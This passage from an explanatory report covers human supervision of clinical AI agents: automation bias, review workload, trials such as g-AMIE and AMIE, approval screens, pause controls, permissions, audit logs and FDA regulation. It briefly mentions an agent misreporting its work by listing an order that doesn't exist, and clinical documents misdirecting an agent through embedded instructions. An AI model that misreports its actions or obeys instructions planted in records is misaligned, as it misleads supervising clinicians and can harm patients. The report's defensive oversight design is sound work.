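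So a high override rate doesn't by itself show that clinicians are careless. Clinicians also follow alerts they should dismiss. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. In another study it cites, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases.

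Fluent text also hides omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 comments on AI summaries inside their record system. When they found inaccuracies, the problem was more often missing or confusing information than invented facts. Pan and colleagues imagine a patient with worsening breathlessness whose summary leaves out a recent change in medication and presents several unlikely diagnoses as one coherent story. The physician may then spend the available time checking those diagnoses and never look for the medication change.

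To find what a summary omits, the physician has to read the chart, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Even ordinary editing took clinicians an average of 4.5 minutes per AI-drafted note in simulations, according to *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools. At that rate, a clinician with 20 visits a day would spend 90 minutes editing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check, so clinicians may well give the least scrutiny to the outputs that need it most.

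In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), Small, Austrian and colleagues gave ten residents at NYU Langone Health ten minutes to read each patient's record and then three minutes to improve each summary. The residents did not know whether a physician or an AI had written it. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions in 200 evaluations. They rated the AI-drafted versions as more complete, but judged that the physician-drafted version had fewer false statements in 26% of evaluations, and the AI-drafted version in 9.5%.

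Most differences in accuracy were slight. The tool used older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its errors often concerned the order of events. In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, Small told Becker's Hospital Review that busy people are prone to automation bias because "it is easy to just copy and paste".

### Fewer errors, more actions

A more accurate agent can still let more errors through if it does more work. With e again as the agent's error rate and c as the share of errors that clinicians catch, and leaving aside any correct actions they spoil, the result for N actions is:

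errors left = N × e × (1 − c)

The table compares three illustrative cases, with one minute of review for each action.

| | Less accurate agent | More accurate agent | More accurate agent, more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Errors left | 2 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Review time | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 500 minutes |
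| Review time per error caught | 33 minutes | 333 minutes | 333 minutes |

At equal volume, the more accurate agent leaves fewer uncorrected errors, even though its supervisors catch only half as large a share of its errors. If its workload rises to about 286 actions while the other agent's stays the same, both leave two uncorrected errors. A hospital that switches to the more accurate agent and gives it five times as much work would therefore have more uncorrected errors than before, despite a lower error rate per action.

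Whether that is a bad result depends on the other 400 actions. If staff had been doing them by hand and getting 2% wrong, they would have made eight errors, on top of the two that the old agent left. Going from ten errors to 3.5 would be a clear improvement. If nobody had needed the extra messages and orders, the hospital would only have added risk.

Reviewing 500 actions would take more than eight hours, so no clinician could do it alongside other work. If the clinic kept to the original 100 minutes, each action would get 12 seconds. If the share of errors caught then fell to 10%, those 100 minutes would prevent half an error and leave 4.5 of the five. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

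These inputs are invented but plausible. The 30% catch rate is close to the one third in Biro's simulation. For the error rates, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes that found a 1.47% rate of invented content and a 3.45% rate of omissions. Twelve seconds is about a third of the time physicians now spend on a message. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* says primary care physicians typically process about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half, or one every 36 seconds.

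Error rates are much higher for whole tasks than those in the table. In recent tests, the best agents failed about half of the long clinical tasks. Supervisors of such an agent would see errors often enough to stay alert, but they might spend most of the day correcting them.

AI systems with nearly the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

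A hospital therefore has to measure review time together with the share of errors that clinicians catch. It can't rely on clinicians' own estimates of the time they save. In the Stanford pilot, nearly a third of physicians estimated that the agent saved them more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured average saving was 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. Message drafts also save little time. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message and cautions that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset it.

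AI-drafted replies to patients can add to clinicians' work. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). They found that the AI drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing (*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing*, Patient Care Online, 2026).

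A sharp fall in review time could mean that the drafts have improved or that reviewers have stopped reading them. To tell the difference, a hospital could insert a few known errors into test cases and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Does supervision wear away skill?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

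The endoscopists may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it. But the researchers did not randomise anyone, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts. In July and August 2026, Sánchez searched for direct evidence of skill loss and found no other study that met the review's criteria. The colonoscopy result is a good reason to measure clinicians' unaided performance, but it does not prove that AI erodes skill across medicine.

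Kantor goes further and suggests that clinicians may now be "at peak oversight", because today's supervisors learned medicine before AI was widespread, while their successors may have to supervise work they never learned to do themselves. Bainbridge's irony would then develop over a generation. A physician who has never worked through an abnormal cholesterol result unaided may struggle to notice that an agent has skipped a step.

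Kantor offers no data for this forecast. The mammography experiment gives it some indirect support, since very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, more training also protected against automation bias. But these studies compare junior and senior clinicians today, so they can't show what a senior physician who trained with AI from the start will be able to do. Medical schools could also still require trainees to handle cases without AI.

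### Where people and AI did better together

The strongest evidence for AI supervised by clinicians comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Sánchez reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, which suggests that radiologists had not become dangerously inattentive. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

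AI also helped endoscopists while they were using it. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, they found adenomas in 54.8% of colonoscopies with AI and 40.4% without it. Clinicians using AI outperformed ordinary practice in both trials, but neither trial tested AI alone, so the results don't show how many of the AI's errors the clinicians corrected.

There is more direct evidence that review helps with documentation. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers can therefore remove many errors when the drafts are poor, but a garbled sentence is much easier to spot than a fluent one that omits a symptom.

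Results for diagnosis are weaker. In a randomised trial with 50 physicians, those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases, against 74% for those with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians therefore did not benefit from much of the model's good advice, which is a different failure from accepting bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial, which gave physicians information in stages, found a modest improvement with GPT-4. Qazi's group found, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, that physicians given accuracy cues alongside ChatGPT's advice scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians without the cues.

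Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when the task is narrow and the clinician can check the output easily. An endoscopist only has to look again at the highlighted spot, while checking a diagnosis can require nearly as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results and easily extends to agents. A physician can check the dose on a pended statin order in seconds, but has to search the record again to check whether the agent overlooked a diagnosis of diabetes.

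## What should a supervising clinician see, and be able to stop?

Before an agent acts, the supervising clinician should see exactly what will change in the record, which chart data support the change, and what the agent looked for but didn't find. While the agent is running, the clinician needs a pause control that works whatever the model does. Afterwards, the clinician needs a log that a busy person can read. Researchers have tested only a few of these features, mostly in simulations. In the most detailed test, physicians' edits often failed to improve the agent's work.

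### What staff want to know

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. Participants wanted to know what an agent had done, what it had changed and why. One nurse also wanted to know "what I can do if I disagree".

Several nurses expected that checking the agent would become a job in itself. Another worried about being unable to stop thinking about work after a shift because the agent would still be running. A hospital could address this by naming a supervisor for each shift, so that responsibility for the agent passes to someone else at handover.

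Few participants had comparable systems at work, so most were describing expectations, and the researchers had given them a definition of agentic AI beforehand. The interviews are therefore a good guide to what information a screen should display, but they are not evidence that displaying it prevents errors.

### The approval screen

For the 54-year-old woman with an LDL of 150 mg/dL, an approval screen might look like this. The details are illustrative.

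| Part of the screen | Example |
|---|---|
| What will change | New order: atorvastatin 20 mg, once daily, 90 tablets; no effect until a clinician signs |
| Evidence | LDL 150 mg/dL on May 4; ten-year risk 6% (PREVENT), with a link to every input |
| Searched for, not found | Diabetes, heart attack, stroke: none in the full problem list or in clinic notes since 2021 |
| Not searched | Scanned letters; records from other hospitals |
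| Reasons against | No record of a discussion with the patient; no recent liver test |
| Choices | Sign, change, reject, request a wider search, pass to a colleague |

The first row should come from the request that the harness will send to the EHR, not from the agent's own description, which could list an order that doesn't exist, like the cardiology referral in *PhysicianBench*. Any change to the request after the clinician signs should cancel the approval. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework, would keep one decision record for each action, cryptographically tied to the action and the information behind it. A separate component would check each action before it ran, then approve it, send it back for revision or veto it.

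The evidence row should show the information the agent had when it made each choice. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that can choose only from a predefined set of options. It records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option. Its developers tested it on past cases, so they don't yet know how clinicians would use these records or whether the records would change decisions.

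The two rows about searches matter most for catching omissions. "No diabetes found" could mean that the agent read the whole problem list or only its first 20 entries. The harness can determine which from the logged searches, which is safer than asking the model how thorough it was. The screen should also show which parts of the record the agent has no permission to read, because the server may leave those out without reporting an error.

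*CliniCARE-Bench* tests whether agents can tell cases that lack necessary evidence from cases that remain medically ambiguous after a full review. A supervising clinician also needs to know which kind of case it is, so that they can ask for another search or a test if evidence is missing, or use their own judgement if the case is ambiguous.

Separate software should supply the reasons against an order, since the agent can't list a fact it missed. This software can use fixed rules to check for allergies, interacting drugs and overdue tests. It should show the clinician only findings that could change the decision, to avoid adding to alert fatigue.

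### The guardrailed AMIE study

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an AI system that interviews patients about their symptoms. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE. It takes the patient's history by text chat but must not give an individual diagnosis or recommend treatment, tests or referrals. It then drafts a note and a message to the patient, and a physician reviews and edits both before deciding whether to send the message. Nobody has to watch the chat, because the physician can do this later.

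The system divides the work among three agents. The first takes a general history, asks questions to test possible diagnoses, and gives the patient a summary to correct. The second screens every reply for individualized advice and can revise it up to three times. The third writes a SOAP note, which has standard sections for the patient's account (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the plan.

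Vedadi and colleagues added the screening agent because they thought instructions alone were not a sufficient safeguard. On labelled conversations from an earlier study, the screening model classified about 96% of replies correctly. The drafted diagnosis has a stronger safeguard, because the patient doesn't receive it until the physician approves its release.

Ten outpatient physicians helped design the review screen, which Vedadi and colleagues call a clinician cockpit. The physicians all preferred the SOAP format and wanted access to the full conversation. The final screen put the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the proposed message on the right. Physicians could edit everything except the transcript and a standard message requesting a follow-up consultation. They then either sent the proposed message or requested the follow-up.

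The study used 60 invented cases. Patient actors played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each comparison group had 20 clinicians, who, like g-AMIE, had to withhold individual advice. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had taken the history. Nineteen other physicians rated the results.

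| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (graded by AI) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

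The physicians' edits reduced the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses more often than they improved it, in 13 of 60 cases compared with about four. The raters also judged that physicians had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of the cases. By contrast, edits tended to improve the diagnoses from the two human groups.

Physicians consistently corrected invented facts, and their edits improved g-AMIE's follow-up recommendations, often by adding urgent referrals or missing tests. A physician's time may therefore be better spent checking facts, follow-up and urgency than rewording a sound diagnosis. The results don't justify removing the physician, because adding one missed emergency referral could matter more than several edits that made a diagnosis slightly worse.

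Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full text consultation. The saving is approximate because the times come from separate studies. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer. In interviews, seven of the reviewing physicians described editing as mentally demanding. They asked for bullet points and more choices, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or arranging emergency care.

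Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the study as a contest between AI and clinicians. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, which suited software better, and the reviewing physicians had no special training either. The study also had no group of physicians consulting as they normally would. A single rater judged whether each conversation contained individual advice, and that judgment is often debatable. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work. g-AMIE took histories and drafted text but did not work in a health record, so the study can't show how well a physician would catch a wrong order hidden in a long agent run.

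### From actors to patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, which it described as topics to discuss with their clinician, so a physician watched every chat live over a video call.

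The physician had to stop a chat if there was an immediate concern about harm to anyone, if the AI caused the patient significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No chat met any of these criteria. Because there were only 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

On three occasions, the supervising physician spoke to the patient to clarify or correct something: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. *The Lancet* published the study in October, according to Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six corrections or additions. Even the lower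 figure shows that a study with no safety stops can still include mistakes.

Even a well-designed summary is of little use if it arrives outside the place and time in which the clinician normally prepares. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), clinicians said they had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's EHR, so research staff had to email the documents. Some clinicians who did receive them found it inefficient to prepare for the same patient twice.

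The study had no comparison group. Live supervision takes up a physician for the whole chat, so it suits early testing better than routine care. Stronger evidence may come from a nationwide randomised study with the US healthcare provider Included Health. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that study as ongoing.

### Pausing a run and reaching a person

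A progress view could show the supervisor the agent's current step, the changes it has already made and the next change it plans to make. The supervisor doesn't need to watch every search, but if the agent has ordered a statin and hasn't yet messaged the patient, the supervisor needs to know both facts before deciding whether to pause the agent.

The pause button should stop the harness from carrying out tool calls, not just ask the model to stop. The screen should then list the changes that have already taken effect, so staff can correct them if necessary.

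*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends that a hospital decide before launch what triggers an automatic pause, who may pause and restart the agent, how staff will do the work while it is paused, and how often they will test the arrangement. For example, an agent that sorts messages might pause if it suddenly sends an unusual share of them to one destination. Testing could reveal that the backup plan depends on someone who doesn't work at night.

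*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that Grow Therapy offers clients between therapy sessions. A second model checked clients' messages for signs of danger across 352,649 conversations. If it detects a serious risk, the system pauses the chat, shows crisis contacts and notifies the client's own therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also switch the coach off for any client.

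Clinicians who reviewed these conversations found that the system was unnecessarily interrupting some people with panic-like symptoms. The company adjusted the threshold and reports that this reduced false alarms without weakening detection of real concerns. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, so independent testing would be more convincing.

A therapist may not read an alert overnight, so the crisis contacts matter. An agent working through test results at 2 a.m. likewise needs a named clinician on call and a backup. As with the warfarin patient, the case should stay open until someone accepts it.

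### Permissions the model cannot change

Each agent should have its own identity in the EHR. If it uses a physician's login, the log can't show whether the agent or the physician placed an order, and the hospital can't block the agent without also locking out the physician.

The agent also needs limits that match its task. A hospital might give the cholesterol agent these permissions:

| Access | Cholesterol agent |
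|---|---|
| May read | Results, diagnoses, medicines and notes for patients in its queue |
| May create | Draft orders, draft messages and follow-up tasks |
| May not do | Sign orders, send messages, close other people's tasks or open other patients' charts |

SMART on FHIR scopes can enforce some of these limits, but the harness or the EHR also needs a rule that rejects any order not marked as a draft. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* notes that many commercial products request broad access because it makes them easier to set up. It advises hospitals to ask for the minimum access each tool needs.

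Giving an agent too little read access is also risky. If it can't open clinic notes, it may miss a past heart attack and recommend the wrong treatment. Hospitals should therefore usually restrict what an agent can change more than what it can read about its own patients, while still protecting privacy.

The most important reason to enforce limits outside the model is that text can misdirect an agent. A model reads clinical notes, patients' messages and scanned letters alongside its instructions, and may mistake something in those documents for an instruction. This could happen by accident or because someone intended it. Before releasing the coach, Scult and colleagues tested it against attempts to misdirect it and hired an outside security company to do the same, but testing can't cover every sentence a patient or clinician might write.

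Permissions must therefore not depend on the agent's judgement. If the cholesterol agent misreads a letter and tries to send a message, the EHR should block the message because the agent isn't permitted to send any, however convincing its reasons seem. The agent could still prepare a misleading draft, so the clinician reviewing it needs to see the source documents.

### Logs, samples and corrections

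*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends logging an agent's actions in as much detail as a person's. Each entry should show which agent acted, for which patient, what it opened or changed, when, and with what result. A supervisor also needs a summary of the log that links to the full entries and puts changes at the top, such as "Draft atorvastatin order created at 2:14 a.m.; no message sent".

Logs can also help explain a bad decision. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* suggests removing particular results from a chart and running the agent again to see which ones it relied on. If reviewers remove the blood pressure from a test copy of the chart and a cholesterol agent still recommends the same statin, the agent may not have used the blood pressure.

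Nobody can read every log, so a hospital has to choose which cases to check. In Scult and colleagues' paper, clinicians review safety events first, then sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily. They also check a random sample of conversations that raised no concern, which is essential because only this sample can reveal problems the automatic checks miss.

*READY or Not* (2026) offers a more formal way to decide which finished cases to accept and which to send for human review. The hospital sets a reliability target and estimates how well reviewers will perform and what their time will cost. In the paper's clinical example, the choice depends on the agent's stated confidence. Cases that the agent gets wrong with high confidence could go unreviewed under that rule, so a hospital using it should still check some high-confidence cases at random.

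Small samples miss many problems. If a share p of the agent's actions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n actions includes at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of actions contain errors, a sample of 20 actions has a 33% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. The reviewer also has to recognise the error, so the chance of catching one is lower. Hospitals should pool samples across days and clinicians rather than rely on a single morning's review that found no errors.

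They should also track how often clinicians change or reject the agent's proposals. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that a rate near zero may mean approval has become automatic.

Correcting an error takes more than cancelling the order. Suppose the agent missed a note about severe muscle pain and a physician signed the statin order. Staff would have to stop the prescription, correct the medication list and the agent's note, tell the patient and the pharmacy, and cancel the repeat test if it is no longer needed. They should also search the logs for later notes, messages or agent runs that used the wrong entry, and check other patients if the same faulty search could have affected them. They should keep the original entry visible in the record, marked as an error, so that anyone reconstructing the patient's care can see what clinicians knew at the time.

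### One supervisor's morning

Suppose an agent has worked overnight through a primary care physician's 41 messages, the number the Wisconsin physicians received over eight clinic hours, and has produced one item for review from each. The clinic gives the physician an hour to review them before the first appointment. The times below are illustrative.

| Work | Items | Review | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
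| Status of the overnight run | – | Look for failed searches, pauses and unfinished work | 3 |
| Cases the agent escalated | 4 | Open the chart and decide what to do | 12 |
| Orders that start, change, renew or stop treatment | 9 | Check each in full before signing | 27 |
| Draft messages about symptoms or treatment | 10 | Check each against the patient's own words and the chart | 15 |
| Completed reminders and routine bookings | 18 | Check three that software has picked at random | 3 |

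The physician checks the run's status first because a failed connection could have affected every patient, then reviews the escalated cases because one might be urgent. If the agent has found a potassium result that needs attention today, the physician phones the patient or passes the case to a named colleague before doing anything else.

For each order, the physician reads what will change, then opens the most important source and checks what the agent didn't search. For the cholesterol patient, the physician looks at the LDL result, the full list of diagnoses and any record of a discussion about treatment. If there has been no discussion, the physician leaves the order unsigned and arranges one. For each draft message, the physician reads the patient's original words before the agent's reply, because a fluent reply can make an alarming symptom easy to overlook.

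The 18 completed actions are within limits the clinic set in advance. Neither the agent nor the physician chooses which three the physician checks. At three a day, one physician would need ten weeks to check 150 actions, but ten physicians pooling their samples could do it in a week. If one of the three is wrong, the physician pauses that type of action and asks the person responsible for the agent to search for similar cases.

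The hour should be split into two blocks with a break between them. Scult and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching for rare events beyond 30 minutes. If time runs out, the remaining orders stay unsigned, and a colleague takes over anything that can't wait. If this happens regularly, the clinic should give the agent less work or the physician more time.

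An hour is only slightly less than the 71 minutes a day that the Wisconsin physicians spent on their inboxes, so the agent has to save time on orders and chart review as well. Good drafts don't guarantee time savings. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated 24 AI-drafted reports as close to their own usual standard, but saved no time because they still had to verify everything. The clinic should time its own reviews for several weeks and schedule that time, including cover for holidays and sick leave.

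Before supervising alone, the physician should practise on simulated queues that include a missing diagnosis, a wrong dose and an order that appears only in the agent's note. The training should also cover how to pause the agent, trace a change through the log and correct the record. A nurse in Mache and colleagues' study warned that without training and involvement, agents would "either be rejected or blindly trusted". The clinic should repeat the exercises after any major change to the model or harness. Nurses and pharmacists who handle the agent's work need the same training and time.

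## Who answers for what an agent does?

A clinician who signs an agent's order usually answers for that decision. The health system answers for how it set up and staffed the agent, and the developer answers for defects in the product. This division dates from before software could place an order. It works less well when an agent acts without a clinician's signature, because no clinician has made a decision about the patient. No published US court ruling appears to cover such a case.

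An agent has no licence that a board could revoke and no money to pay damages. Professional rules place responsibility first on the clinician. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US physicians, advised in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for how they use AI. Nurses and pharmacists have duties under their own licences, so a pharmacist who dispenses a dangerous dose may have to answer for it even if a physician signed the order.

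### When decision-support software is not a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, excludes several kinds of software. One exclusion covers administrative work such as scheduling and billing. Another covers decision-support software that meets four conditions:

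1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. To meet the fourth, software should explain in plain language how it reaches a recommendation, and show which patient data it used and what was missing. The FDA had previously treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law itself doesn't exempt this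 software, and the FDA can reverse its policy.

The cholesterol agent fits the exclusion reasonably well as long as it only shows the physician the LDL result, the risk estimate with its inputs, and the guideline. It fits less well once it prepares an order, because the order also depends on everything the agent searched for and didn't find. If each call in a 27-call run returned the 10,000 characters that the *PhysicianBench* harness allows, the basis for the order would be 270,000 characters long, about the length of a short book, which a physician could review in principle but not between two appointments.

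An agent that places the order itself has a more basic problem with the third condition, because it no longer gives anyone a recommendation. A physician could use a complete log to review the basis for the order afterwards, but the patient may already have taken the medicine. The same agent might also book the repeat test, which looks like administrative work, so one product can contain some functions that count as devices and others that don't. Hospitals' own rules have a similar gap, since most academic medical centres wrote theirs for AI that advises (*Agentic Safety and Guardrails*).

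Software that counts as a device can still reach the market. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, a narrow product that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision, in December 2025. UpDoc's model handles the conversation, backed by a fixed protocol, so the clearance is little guide to whether the FDA would clear agents that choose their own steps.

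### The FDA's two axes

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

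*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes grading each function on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, with four levels: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

In examples Innolitics gives from the paper, a cardiovascular risk score is non-directive. Among examples that only give advice, using hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and adjusting a long-acting insulin dose ranks high. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

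An output's effect matters more than its wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A developer therefore couldn't make an agent less directive just by relabelling its statin recommendation as information.

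The third step is too broad to help anyone decide how to supervise an agent. "Supervision" could mean that a physician signs every order or that a nurse reads the logs at the end of the week, and Liu and Liu use that difference to separate A2 from A3. The FDA may well settle this later, since Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency asked separately about agents, including their use of outside tools and their ability to take several steps alone.

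The grid also works poorly for harm that builds up over several steps. Postponing the warfarin patient's blood test and closing the reminder would each rank low on consequences. The FDA already proposes to judge a chatbot over a realistic conversation, because a chatbot that starts with general information can drift into giving instructions. An agent's actions likewise need to be judged as a series.

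### Testing software as medicine tests physicians

No developer can test every question a clinician might ask a language model. Medical schools and licensing boards can't test physicians on every case either, so they examine them on a sample, supervise them in practice and reassess them later. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach for software.

The first stage is benchmarking, or testing the product outside patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements: three on safety, four on clinical proficiency, two on how well results hold up across repeated runs and different patients, and one on agents. The last covers whether an agent plans within safe limits, detects when a tool has failed, and stops for a person before an irreversible action.

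In the second stage, the developer confirms the results in more realistic conditions. The paper lists five ways to do this: testing on past patients' data, running the product in the background without showing its output to staff, using trained actors as patients, having clinicians judge real cases, and following patients in a prospective study. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study.

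This approach suits agents well. The FDA would test the finished product as configured for use, not the language model alone, which makes sense because the harness can greatly change a model's score. Repeated runs would also expose an agent that completes a task once and fails it the next time.

Choosing a standard for comparison is harder. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. A product that matched the median clinician would still make that clinician's mistakes, and meeting the standard would not determine who compensates a patient harmed by one.

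The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch measures only one version of a product, while monitoring can catch later failures. It sells regulatory services to developers and says the change would save developers money. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) points out that an agent approved in January might work quite differently by July, which is a good reason for monitoring. But the approach would leave more faults for the first patients and their clinicians to discover, and clinicians often miss faults in AI output. Monitoring would therefore need independent checks of a sample of cases, an option the FDA includes.

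### Objections and the guidance to come

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but objects to the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability. The Chamber wants the FDA to test performance on specific tasks. The *PhysicianBench* results support this objection. GPT-5.5 did about twice as well in endocrinology as in nephrology and urology, a difference that a single "competent" label would hide from a kidney specialist.

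The Chamber, whose members include device makers and AI developers, also wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on each axis. Without them, two companies could describe the same function differently. The Chamber fears that sharp lines between categories would lead developers to design around those lines instead of reducing risk. It also asks the FDA to apply the exclusions in section 520(o) before using the grid. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether an order prepared by an agent qualifies for an exclusion.

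The Chamber and the FDA differ over tools for patients. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), these tools may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors. The Chamber replies that the risk depends on what happens between the output and the treatment. Information for a patient to discuss at a later visit is less risky than advice to change a medicine today. Both points can be true, and an agent that renews a prescription based on a patient's answers would be high-risk on either view.

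Developers normally set requirements for a product and then test whether it meets them, but Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, objects that the paper doesn't explain how to write requirements for software whose output varies. She also doubts that the FDA will accept more uncertainty before sale, because it has offered similar trades before and been reluctant to make them. In the United States, the states license physicians, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

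The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to Taylor (2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It also aims to finalise guidance on how developers of AI devices should apply to sell them and manage them afterwards. The FDA must take public comment on a draft before finalising it, so many hospitals will choose their first agents before the generative AI guidance is final.

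### What the American Medical Association wants

In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) voted to lobby for laws under which AI tools must "be used at the direction of the treating physician", as Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) reports. The tools would also need auditable data on safety and efficacy. The same resolution directs the AMA to study the licensing of autonomous AI. An earlier proposal, AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted in March, was less favourable to licensing. It called for model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing, and against independent licences for AI "providers".

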